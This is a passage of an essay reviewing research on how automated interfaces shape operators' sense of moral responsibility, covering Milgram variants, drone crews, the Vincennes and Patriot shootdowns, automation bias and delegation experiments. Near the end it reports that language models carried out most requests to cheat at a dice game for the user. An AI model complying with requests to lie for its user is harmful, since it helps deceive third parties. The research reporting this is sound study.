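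She offers no evidence that the dog changed anyone's decision. A researcher could easily test this by giving officers the same exercise with and without the dog and comparing the targets they chose. The dog may not have been a deliberate choice, since Excel in those years came with a set of animated help characters that included one. That is a poor excuse for leaving it in, because designers who build on someone else's software are responsible for its defaults, and the tone of a feature made for everyday spreadsheets may not suit planning a missile strike.

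The more serious example is APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), a score that hospitals use to judge when further treatment of a very ill patient would be futile. Doctors generally regard it as a good predictor for groups but not for individuals. If, say, 95 of every 100 patients with a certain score die, a doctor cannot tell from the score whether a particular patient is one of the other five. APACHE's designers therefore recommended it for consultation only, and advised against a "closed loop" in which the score alone would determine whether to remove life support.

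Cummings describes how staff could go from consulting the score to following it by default, without anyone deciding that they should. If the score repeatedly proves right, overworked staff may begin to rely on it for hard decisions. A bad score could then become their rule of thumb for withdrawing treatment, and they could tell themselves that the computer turned off the life support.

This is a hypothesis, and Cummings reports no ward where it happened. Deferring to an accurate score is not always an evasion either, since ignoring good statistics in order to feel the full weight of a decision does not make someone a better doctor. But the score estimates only the chance of survival, while the decision to withdraw treatment also depends on what the patient wanted and how much suffering a small chance is worth. A doctor who lets even a good estimate settle the decision has skipped its moral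 part.

### What Milgram found about distance

Cummings's main evidence on distance comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told each participant to give another man, the "learner", an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test, and to raise the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. Cummings writes that 70% of participants refused when the learner was in sight, compared with 35% when he was in a remote place.

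The 70% comes from a condition that required more than sight. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the counts for each version of the experiment against Milgram's handwritten data sheets. The four versions that varied the learner's distance came out like this:

| Position of the learner | Went on to 450 volts | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Next room, no voice | 26 of 40 | 35% |
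| Next room, protests audible through the wall | 25 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Same room, a few feet away | 16 of 40 | 60% |
| Same room, participant presses his hand onto the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 70% |

Sixty per cent of participants refused when they could see the learner, and 70% refused only when they had to hold his hand down. Cummings's general point survives this correction, but 60% is the fairer comparison because no interface requires its user to hold the victim's hand. The second row should worry designers more, because hearing the learner cry out through the wall changed the result by only one person in forty. That gives little reason to hope that a microphone on the gravel bar would make the dam operator more careful.

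Milgram ran these conditions one after another, so something other than distance may have differed between them. Dolinski and Grzyb (2024) randomly assigned 160 people to four room arrangements and stopped each session at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) reports that 57 of 80 participants obeyed every instruction when the learner was in the room, compared with 70 of 80 when he was elsewhere. With the experimenter beside them, 69 of 80 obeyed, compared with 59 of 80 without. Obedience was highest when the experimenter was in the room and the learner was not. Many control rooms also have a supervisor close by and the people at risk far away, so some of the detachment that Cummings attributes to the screen may come from the supervisor.

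In *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram offered several explanations for the effect of closeness, only some of which a better display could address. Seeing the victim arouses empathy, makes him harder to put out of mind, and makes the link between pressing a switch and hurting someone clearer. A good camera feed could do all of this to some degree. But a victim in the same room can also become an ally against the experimenter and, unlike the campers on the dam operator's screen, can watch the person hurting him, which may make that person feel shame.

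Another condition in Milgram's series resembles a modern interface more closely. Participants read out the test questions while somebody else pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. Haslam and colleagues found that none of the ten textbooks they surveyed mentioned this result. An operator who approves a target while software does the rest is similarly one step removed from the harm, even if she sees it clearly. These experiments have weaknesses, though, because many participants doubted that the shocks were real and the experimenter often departed from his script.

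*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) came closer to comparing two displays, using virtual reality. According to the review *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience*, 23 participants saw and heard a virtual student throughout, while for the other 11 a curtain came down, after which they could communicate with the student only by text. All 11 text users gave every shock, and 6 of the other 23 participants withdrew. If the display made no difference, all six withdrawals would fall in the larger group by chance about one time in thirteen, so the result is only suggestive.

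### Killing from far away

Cummings also relies on Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist, whose *On Killing* (1995) plots soldiers' resistance to killing against their distance from the enemy. Resistance is high in hand-to-hand fighting and falls as the range increases, from bayonets to pistols and rifles, then to bombers and artillery. Grossman reports almost no refusals to fire at long range but significant numbers at close range. He also thinks that video screens and thermal sights create their own kind of distance, which he calls "Nintendo warfare".

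Historians have attacked part of the basis for Grossman's claims. He drew heavily on S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian who claimed that no more than a quarter of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in combat. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller concluded that Marshall had apparently invented the systematic data collection behind that figure. Grossman's curve would be hard to interpret even if every refusal in it were genuine. A soldier in a bayonet fight may hold back from terror rather than pity, while the members of a bomber crew face a different danger and can watch one another. The curve also combines physical distance with what the killer can see. It puts snipers in the same long-range category as anti-armour missiles, although a sniper may see his victim's face through the scope.

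The psychologist Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues tested how distance affects killing in a controlled experiment with ladybirds. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that each of 317 students received ten ladybirds in clear capsules and a fake machine that appeared to grind them up. The students were told to kill at least two and could kill all ten. Some sat two feet from the machine, and others worked it from another room while they watched and listened by video link. The remote students chose to kill more. Whether they believed the machine was nearby or across the country made no significant difference. According to CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), students who chose to kill more also reported fewer negative emotions.

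This experiment directly supports the first step in Cummings's argument, though only for insects. It also shows that a live feed does not necessarily cancel the effect of distance, since the remote students could see and hear the machine.

The evidence from simulated shooting is weaker. In *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*, Petras, ten Oever and Jansma (2016) had thirty volunteers watch human figures appear in a virtual desert, either from about two metres away or from farther away and above. Half of them had to shoot soldiers and spare civilians, while the rest only had to spot the soldiers. Brain recordings suggested that the shooters, but not the spotters, were less alert in the distant view. But the shooters fired equally fast and made few errors from either viewpoint. The brain signal that the researchers had originally chosen as a measure of conflict varied with distance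 similarly in both groups. Also, only the shooters heard shots and saw bodies fall, so the groups differed in more than the moral content of their instructions.

### Drone crews

Petras and colleagues suggest that killing through a screen, as drone crews do, may affect people less. They cite a US Air Force study in which 4% of drone operators screened positive for a heightened risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with estimates of 12% to 17% for veterans of close combat in Iraq or Afghanistan. However, nobody was shooting at the drone operators, and fear for one's own life is a major cause of the disorder. The operators could therefore have a lower rate and still feel just as strongly about the people they killed.

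Other research suggests that a screen can make victims feel closer. A crew may watch a target closely for a long time before a strike and then see the result. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, a study of stress symptoms among Israeli drone operators, describes operators who see dead bodies on their screens, some several times during their service. They are psychologically on the battlefield despite being physically far from the fighting. The review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* links the work to moral injury, the guilt, shame and turmoil that can follow when people violate their deepest ethical beliefs. Killing without any risk to oneself can add to this inner conflict, and drone operators lack the comrades who help deployed soldiers cope.

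Drone crews who feel guilty about a strike have not handed responsibility for it to a computer, so they are a counterexample to the idea that screens always detach people from what they do. Their guilt doesn't settle whether a screen makes people readier to fire, because guilt comes after the strike, whereas a buffer would work before it. A crew could hesitate less than soldiers on the ground and still suffer for it later. To find out, researchers would need to compare decisions to fire rather than rely on accounts of operators' distress.

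The missile planner with the cartoon dog and the drone operator both work at a screen far from their targets, but only the drone operator sees people. How the display identifies those people may also matter. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024) asked 2,204 people, in five experiments, about a pilot who must decide whether to bomb a dangerous enemy when the bomb will also kill a bystander. Few endorsed the bombing if the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many did if nobody knew who the bystander was. Even when it is accurate, the label "unidentified person" may therefore make a strike easier to approve than "possible civilian" would.

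Displays can also damage moral agency without affecting anyone's emotions. *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* (2016) compares a commander at his console to the man in philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching characters without understanding them. On this view, a command system undermines the commander's moral agency if it leads him to process symbols without grasping their meaning, or if it prevents him from finding out whether they are true. The paper's example is the warship Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner by mistake. This gives the designer of the dam console a reason to include a camera even if the disputed claims about the psychology of distance are wrong.

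### Do people see the computer as an agent?

For the second step in her argument, Cummings cites Batya Friedman and Lynette Millett's interviews with 29 male computer science students in California. In *It's the Computer's Fault* (1995), Friedman and Millett investigated whether people who blame the computer mean it. They asked the students whether computers can make decisions and have intentions, then described two computer errors, one that exposed a cancer patient to too much radiation and one that rejected a qualified job applicant. In different versions of each story, no human took part, somebody with little authority or expertise ran the system, such as a hospital orderly, or a qualified person oversaw it, such as the attending physician.

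Of the students, 79% thought that computers can make decisions and 45% thought that computers have intentions, while 83% attributed at least one of these capacities to computers. On average, only 21% of the students, about six people, consistently blamed the computer for the error. This proportion did not differ significantly between the versions with a physician, an orderly or nobody in charge.

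The students' reasons suggest that even those six may not have blamed the computer in the way they blamed people. When students blamed the computer, 96% of their reasons referred to its part in the events that led to the harm, whereas 80% of their reasons for blaming people referred to a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. Blaming the computer therefore seems mostly to have meant that it was one of the causes, as a faulty valve could be. Every student who thought that computers make decisions also thought that those decisions differ from human ones.

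Cummings writes that these students "hold computers at least partially responsible" for errors, though the finding applies to only a fifth of them. She then infers that accountability will erode if computers can weaken users' sense of their own moral agency. The interviews don't show that computers can do this, because the students were judging other people's disasters and had not operated a system themselves. People can also blame a computer without blaming themselves any less. Friedman and Millett drew the more modest conclusion that designers should make it clear through the system that a person is responsible for the consequences of using it.

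### From authority to accountability

Cummings's idea of the computer as an authority draws an analogy with Milgram's experimenter, and the strength of that analogy depends on why people obeyed him. Milgram thought that obedient participants saw themselves as instruments of another person's wishes and so no longer felt responsible. If so, a trusted computer might well take the experimenter's place. But Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, note that this account has many critics, most of whom rely on indirect or anecdotal evidence. Dolinski and Grzyb think that participants were torn between hurting the learner and letting down an experimenter who had prepared the study and paid them. If they are right, a computer has much less influence over its users, since it has no feelings for them to hurt. An operator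 might instead fear disappointing the employer who bought the system or the supervisor who expects her to follow it.

People defer to computers about facts. In an experiment that Cummings cites, 39 of 40 participants followed incorrect automated advice at least once, although they could have checked it against other indications. This doesn't show that they would follow a computer's advice to do something they knew was morally wrong. The military cadets who said they bore less responsibility when an AI system advised them are better evidence that responsibility shifts, because they were making decisions about harm. However, they were reporting on a simulation, and the experiment did not establish that they saw the system as an authority.

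The last step, from a weaker sense of responsibility to weaker accountability, has some experimental support in the reverse direction. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), whose work Cummings also describes, told participants in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their strategies and results. Those participants missed fewer problems, followed fewer wrong cues and performed better overall. People check a machine more carefully when they expect to answer for the outcome. Deployers can use this by requiring operators to give reasons, whatever the screen looks like, but the study doesn't show that the screen made anyone feel less accountable.

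Cummings suggests that designers involve as few people as possible in each decision. Individuals make less effort in groups, an effect psychologists call social loafing, and she suspects that a computer becomes one more member of the group to whom people can pass responsibility, though she acknowledges that this needs more research. Milgram's results point to a drawback that she doesn't discuss. In one version of his experiment, two other "teachers", both actors, refused to go on, and only 4 of the 40 participants then continued to 450 volts. An operator who works alone with a computer has no colleague who might refuse first.

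## Recommendations, vetoes and the number of options on offer

An operator's chance to refuse depends heavily on how her console presents the decision. The designer chooses which readings she sees, whether the software recommends an action, how long she has to respond, and what the system does if she doesn't. Suppose the dam console shows the lake level, recommends opening both gates and will open them in thirty seconds unless she presses "stop". She has a veto, but she will probably use it only if she already suspects that somebody is on the gravel bar.

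### A display that left out the trend

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The plane was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the crew misread data from the ship's Aegis air-defence system and concluded that the plane was flying as fast as a fighter and descending, possibly to attack. Captain Will Rogers judged it a threat and ordered the crew to fire two missiles at it.

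Cummings blames a poorly designed display, particularly its failure to show how fast a target's altitude was changing. To find out whether the plane was climbing, controllers had to compare readings taken at different times and subtract them in their heads, on scratch pads or with a calculator, during a battle. Suppose a controller reads 9,000 feet and, twenty seconds later, 10,000 feet. The plane is climbing at 50 feet per second, but he knows this only if he remembers the first number. A computer that holds both readings can calculate this instantly and draw an upward arrow next to the plane's symbol.

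The captain had even less information. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* reported that the large screens he was probably watching would not have shown speed or altitude. He depended on what the radar operators told him.

Officials defended the system. One told the Los Angeles Times, in *Sources Admit Humans to Blame in Iranair Downing*, that there were "no problems with Aegis", because the ship's tapes contained no data that would justify the crew's conclusion. This is compatible with Cummings's criticism, since a system can measure altitude correctly and still present it in a form that frightened people misread. The Pentagon seems to have accepted part of this criticism. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon disciplined nobody but announced changes to the devices that display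 information about approaching targets.

The missing figure was one of several causes. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how an operator picked up a military identification signal from an aircraft on the ground and attributed it to the airliner taking off. A sailor then checked the flight schedule but overlooked the airliner, partly because the room was dark, the two airports were in different time zones and the plane was late. Rogers was therefore told that an Iranian F-14 fighter had taken off. People who expect a fighter are likely to read ambiguous numbers as an attack. An upward arrow would have contradicted that expectation, though nobody can know whether it would have been enough.

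### Ten seconds to object

During the Iraq war in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Cummings writes that the displays were confusing and often incorrect, and that operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The operators also admitted that they lacked training in a very complex system of "management by exception", in which the machine goes ahead unless a person intervenes. (Cummings dates the war to 2004, but the Army report she cites is from 2003.)

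On the Vincennes, a missile left the ship only because the captain ordered it. A Patriot operator had ten seconds to veto a launch, and in that time had to notice the alert, find the aircraft on the display, look for some sign that it was friendly, decide that the computer was wrong and press the button. An operator who needed fifteen seconds would have allowed the launch without agreeing to it. An investigator therefore can't treat the absence of a veto as approval, because the operator may still have been trying to work out what was happening.

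Designers of air defences can fairly reply that the enemy sets the time limit. If a missile will land within a minute, people may die while the system waits for approval. That argument is strong for missiles but weaker for aircraft, and designers need not use the same default for both. A longer window would not guarantee a better check either, because an operator who trusts the machine may spend it doing nothing. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that over-reliance on automated systems erodes people's ability to control them meaningfully.

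### Following a machine known to be fallible

*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment that she and her colleagues published in 1999. Eighty students performed tasks modelled on flying an airliner. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

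Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none. Cummings's figure of 39 out of 40 comes from this experiment, although the percentages in Skitka's report correspond to 38 out of 39.

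These students underrated the aid, guessing that its instructions were correct about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. It also helped them overall, as they responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the unaided group. A designer who looked only at average performance would keep the aid, and for many jobs that would be right, but where a few rare events involve people's lives, average performance leaves out most of what matters.

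Students who said the aid allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the tasks tended to make more errors of both kinds. This fits Cummings's idea that people hand responsibility to the computer, but the students answered the question after the tasks, and anyone who had relied on the aid might describe it that way.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka's group tried several remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference, and neither did adding a second crew member to help monitor the display or telling students beforehand to check each instruction. Teaching students about the two kinds of error was the only remedy that helped, and it reduced only one kind. Students with this training followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Parasuraman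 and Manzey were therefore right that training doesn't prevent automation bias, though it can reduce it. A designer who only adds a reminder to the screen will probably achieve very little.

False computer warnings can mislead professional pilots too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit computer falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, though the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of fire. Afterwards, the same pilots said the computer's message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

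Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students make fewer of these errors when they expect to have to justify their performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar effect among 52 students who had to identify targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. However, *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on professional pilots. Pilots who already felt accountable did better, though the researchers ran that analysis after seeing the data. Perhaps a formal demand adds little for professionals who already have a settled sense of how accountable they are. If so, airlines and armies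 can't expect a rule that operators must explain themselves to help experienced staff as much as it helps undergraduates.

### Advice about whom to kill

Skitka's students could have checked the aid against their gauges. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used a simulated drone campaign to test what happens when people can't check. Participants saw eight images in succession, each shown for 650 milliseconds with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then came back without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence, and a robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The experimenters had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had described itself as fallible. Nobody told the participants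 whether their answers were right.

When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3% in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. They still used some of their own judgement. They were more likely to change an answer that had been wrong, and less willing to abandon the judgement that a target was civilian than the judgement that it was an enemy. The robot's appearance mattered little. People reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a lifelike humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when an inert machine showed its verdict in a text box, so designers would probably do little to weaken an adviser's influence by making it less human.

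"Overtrust" may be a harsh word for this behaviour, because the participants were on average only about 55% confident in their first answers and had no evidence that the robot was any less accurate than they were. An organisation would be more at fault if it supplied such an adviser without finding out how accurate it was and telling the operators.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice. That may help, but their participants had already committed to an answer, with no time limit, before the robot gave its opinion. They lacked a chance to look at the evidence again.

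Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied advice about what ought to matter, whereas Holbrook's task had a correct answer. For three months, 62 US military cadets carried out command exercises with an assistant, a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Each cadet then answered a written dilemma about a war, with five options. These ranged from saving all the civilians and losing all the soldiers, with six million total deaths, to saving all the soldiers and losing all the civilians, with four million.

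The cadets first chose without advice. They chose again after reading a recommendation from their assistant, a robot or a human, to minimise total deaths, and a third time after reading the opposite recommendation, to minimise civilian deaths. After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, and 28 of those 30 changed it again after the second. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original answer. The robot and the human had almost the same effect, changing the answers of 49% and 48% of their cadets, even though several cadets objected that a computer does not understand morality.

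Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered three times without advice, so some of the change in answers may have come from asking the same question repeatedly. A questionnaire about millions of deaths is also far from a real command decision, even after months of realistic exercises. Still, each recommendation gave the cadets only a consideration to put first and no new facts, and about half of them went along with it. This is a good reason to follow the researchers' advice and have displays present competing values together. A dam console that shows only the risk to the dam in effect recommends protecting the dam.

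In an Australian project, AI labels had no significant effect on cadets' decisions. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes two rounds of experiments held in 2024. Cadets controlled a simulated remote gun and watched clips of about twenty seconds in which a stranger appeared near their comrades and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone. The on-screen label for the object was correct, wrong or missing. In the first round, 54 cadets saw clear footage and made the right decision 77.6% of the time. Suspecting that the scenes had been too easy, the researchers darkened and blurred the footage for another 27 cadets, who were right 69.4% of the time. The labels still made no significant difference.

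The researchers point out that the scenes were simple and the cadets had plenty of time. Many cadets also stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. With only 27 people in the second round, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The correct labels did not help either, which also makes the result less reassuring. One of the harmless objects was an unusually shaped camera. For a figure in military clothing in the clear footage, the researchers' model put the chance of a correct decision at 94% when he held a rifle and at 32% when he held the camera. These findings are as worrying for designers who hope that labels will prevent such shootings as for those who fear that operators will follow labels blindly.

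The difference between these experiments' results probably has much to do with how easily people could check the advice. The Australian cadets could watch the stranger throughout and had nothing else to do. Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of something they saw for less than a second. Skitka's students had accurate gauges, but they were also steering. If this is right, advice influences operators most when they are busy or the evidence is poor, which is also when designers have the most reason to provide it.

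### One selectable action, or several

A recommendation leaves the other actions available, but designers can also disable actions that the software classifies as unsafe. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth et al., 2026) examined how this affects people's sense of responsibility, using data from 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone online. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs et al., 2024) had already reported the same experiment's effects on autonomy and motivation.

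Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from the drone's camera, with readings such as battery level, altitude and wind speed. After thirty seconds, a sound and highlighted icons warned of a problem, such as a failing battery or an obstacle ahead. Ten seconds later the video disappeared and six actions appeared: fly higher, fly lower, go left, go right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had seven seconds to choose. One group could select any of the six actions. For the other groups, a simulated AI system greyed out all but four, two or one. Participants could also decline to choose, but then the drone crashed.

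In each of the first nine videos, exactly one action saved the drone, and the software always left it available. The researchers made every action in the tenth video lead to a crash so that everyone would experience at least one. Participants then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" and with similar statements about the system and its developer.

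People with one selectable action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. Ratings of responsibility did not differ significantly among the other three groups. The one-option group decided fastest and most accurately, but felt less autonomous than the rest and found the work less meaningful than those with two or six options did. The gaps grew over the ten rounds, although participants worked with the system for only about ten minutes.

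We can learn little from the one-option group's accuracy, because the experimenters had removed every wrong answer. If the software had left the right action selectable in only eight cases out of ten, people with one option could have saved the drone in at most those eight, and they would have had no way to correct the machine in the other two. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends on a level of accuracy that real systems rarely reach.

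Reducing the options from six to two did not significantly improve accuracy over the whole experiment. Besides the right answer, the researchers offered actions that people in an earlier study had picked most often, so the two-option group had to choose between the right answer and a tempting mistake. The statistical models in *Give Me a Choice* imply that this group was right about half the time on its first decision, no better than chance. The six-option group started about fifteen percentage points lower but had nearly caught up by the ninth round.

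Among people with at least two options, those who felt more autonomous also decided more accurately. Faas and colleagues see this as a sign that autonomy supports performance. But success could equally have made participants feel more autonomous, since they learned after every video whether they had saved the drone.

*Don't blame me* contains an inconsistency that affects its interpretation. The abstract reports that participants' views of the AI's responsibility did not change between groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. It says only that the ratings "varied more", without giving a direction. If people with one option blamed the AI more, they were passing responsibility to a machine that can't be held accountable. If they did not, they gave up some responsibility without assigning it to anyone else. The developer is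 an obvious candidate, but ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups.

The other inconsistency concerns how often participants deliberately rejected every action on offer. The discussion gives 44 rejections out of 2,800 decisions, but the group figures (22 with one option, 11 with two, 6 with four and 11 with six) add up to 50. The 2,800 total also implies 280 participants, the number recruited, rather than the 274 whose data the researchers analysed. Rejections made up less than 2% of decisions on either count, so the error changes nothing important. Faas and colleagues think people rarely refused because refusing could not save the drone. Participants also had little reason to refuse because the software had offered them the right action every time until the last video.

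### Why two options may still be a pseudo-choice

Organisations put a person in charge of an automated system partly to catch its mistakes and partly so that somebody is accountable for what it does. In the drone experiment, disabling every action except one prevented mistakes but made people feel less responsible. That feeling is reasonable, because a person who can only approve or let the drone crash has hardly decided anything. Leaving two or more actions preserved the feeling of responsibility but did not significantly improve accuracy. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove ineffective options as long as a meaningful decision remains. They also ask whether the law should require human oversight where the human contributes nothing.

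A designer could escape this dilemma dishonestly. If two buttons are enough to make people feel responsible, a company can provide two buttons and blame the operator when something goes wrong. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices in both papers.

In the tenth video shown by Faas and colleagues, every available action led to a crash, so people with six buttons had no more power to save the drone than people with one. Yet they felt more responsible for the crash. Faas and colleagues interpret participants' ratings as evidence that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but nobody had one in that video. Part of the difference has a less troubling explanation. Many people with several options had already crashed drones by choosing badly and may have had those crashes in mind, while the one-option group had seen almost none. Even so, the number of buttons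 was a poor guide to how much control people had.

An operator has a real choice between two actions only if the outcome depends on which one she selects. If a dam console offers "open gate 1" and "open gate 2", and either would flood the gravel bar where people are camping, she can't protect them by choosing carefully. She must also know how the options differ. If one gate sends the water down a different channel but the screen doesn't show which, she has power over the outcome but no way to use it responsibly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) includes both requirements in its four conditions for effective oversight, which are causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions.

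Faas and colleagues go further, arguing that if an AI leaves one suitable and one unsuitable action, it would be unreasonable to hold the person morally responsible. That seems too strong, and it would also apply to their own two-option group in the first nine videos. A driver who can only brake or accelerate towards a child has one suitable option, and we would certainly blame him for accelerating. He is responsible because he can tell which option is suitable. The drone overseers had seven seconds and a tempting wrong answer, so many of them probably could not tell.

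An operator who is offered a single option can still have a real choice, depending on what happens if she refuses. Refusing was pointless for the drone's overseer because the drone would then crash. But an officer whose console proposes one strike has a real choice if she can refuse it without anyone dying as a result. Designers therefore need to work out what follows from each possible response, including no response, before they can say how much control they have left to the operator.

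## How instructions are given to a machine, and who feels responsible for the result

An operator who picks an action from a menu uses the designer's wording. If she instead types a goal, such as "hold the lake at 142 metres", she chooses the words herself and leaves the software to work out how to achieve it. Interfaces differ in how much they leave to the software, so they also differ in how explicitly a person must ask for something wrong to have it done.

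### Four ways to instruct a machine

Suppose a manager at the dam wants to lower the lake quickly and resents having to sound the siren and wait twenty minutes before each release. She can get the software to skip the warning in four ways.

A dam operator can give the control software explicit rules for each situation, such as "if the lake is above 143 metres, open the gates without sounding the siren". Anyone who reads the rule can see what she asked for. She can also train the software on example data, such as last summer's logs, in which a hurried crew often left the siren off. She has then chosen a bad example but written nothing about sirens, and she may not have read the logs closely. She can set a goal by moving a dial from "caution" towards "speed", and the software works out that the siren slows the work. Or she can use ordinary language, which can be as plain as a rule ("skip the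 siren tonight") or as vague as a dial setting ("get it down by six, whatever it takes").

A manager who instructs the machine through the logs or the dial can say afterwards that she never asked for a release without warning. This may be true, because she can turn a dial to "speed" without thinking of the siren. An investigator who finds the dial at "speed" cannot tell whether she thought of it.

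### Cheating at dice

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people ask for more cheating when they can ask for it indirectly. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one US cent for every point they reported, whatever the die had shown. The rolls totalled 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting a 6 every time earned 60. The stakes were tiny, but earlier researchers had found that behaviour in this game predicts real dishonesty such as fare-dodging.

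In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, while the other three had to let a simple program report them. The rules group entered the number the program should report for each face of the die. The example-data group chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program on, in which the reports were always accurate, sometimes too high or always 6. The goal group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The second experiment, with 801 people, was the same except that people offered the program could decline it and report the rolls themselves.

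The third experiment tested instructions written in ordinary language. Each of 390 people reported rolls themselves, wrote an instruction for a chatbot and wrote another for a human agent, in random order. Afterwards they stated what they had meant each agent to report, and the researchers used these answers to classify the instructions as honest or dishonest.

| How people reported or gave instructions | What cheating required | Honest |
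|---|---|---|
| Reporting for oneself | Entering a false number | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Writing, for instance, that a 2 becomes a 6 | About 75% |
| Example data | Choosing a set with inflated reports | About 50% |
| Goal dial | Moving the dial away from "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |
| Ordinary language | Asking for it in words, plainly or vaguely | About 75% of instructions |

The first four figures were nearly the same in the first two experiments, so people who chose to use the program cheated about as much as people who had to. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to choose the program when it came with example data or a dial, since those offered better cover for cheating, but about half chose it whichever method they were offered. This makes it harder to blame the cheating entirely on dishonest people looking for an excuse. Many people apparently chose the program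 with a dial for other reasons and then used the dial dishonestly, which makes the designer's decision to provide one matter more.

The dial's figure is hard to interpret because only one of the seven positions counted as honest. Somebody who left the dial near the middle without much thought counted as a partial cheat, and people choosing at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time. However, the main findings held when the researchers repeated their analysis using the size of the reported numbers instead of these categories.

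The researchers had not expected the share of people who reported honestly to drop from 95% to 75% with explicit rules. Someone who writes a rule that a 2 becomes a 6 is lying explicitly, so vague instructions cannot explain why more people cheated. The rule-writers may have cheated more because they had to decide to do so only once, while people reporting for themselves had to enter a false number for each roll. Handing over the task seems to matter as well as the wording of the instructions.

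Ordinary language could have worked like the dial, since people were free to write "make me as much as you can". But the writers judged only about 25% of their own instructions dishonest, roughly the same share as with rules. People may have been less willing to ask for a lie in their own words than to move a dial. Before writing, the participants had also watched short videos of honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest instructions, which must have made the moral choice hard to miss. Independent readers judged 40% of the instructions dishonest, mostly because they saw more partial cheating than the writers did. Some writers may have understated what they wanted, even to themselves.

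Participants who wrote instructions did not ask machines for significantly more cheating than they asked of humans. In a later experiment, Köbis and colleagues replaced the dice with a tax on earnings, and the tax went to the Red Cross. The 695 participants in the analysis wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income on average and machines to declare 82.9%. The gap is statistically reliable but small, and far smaller than the differences between instruction methods. In January 2025, Köbis and colleagues tested four language models, which newer models have since superseded. The models carried out between 79% and 98% of the requests for full cheating at dice, whereas about half of the human agents refused such requests.

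### Was a lower moral cost the cause?

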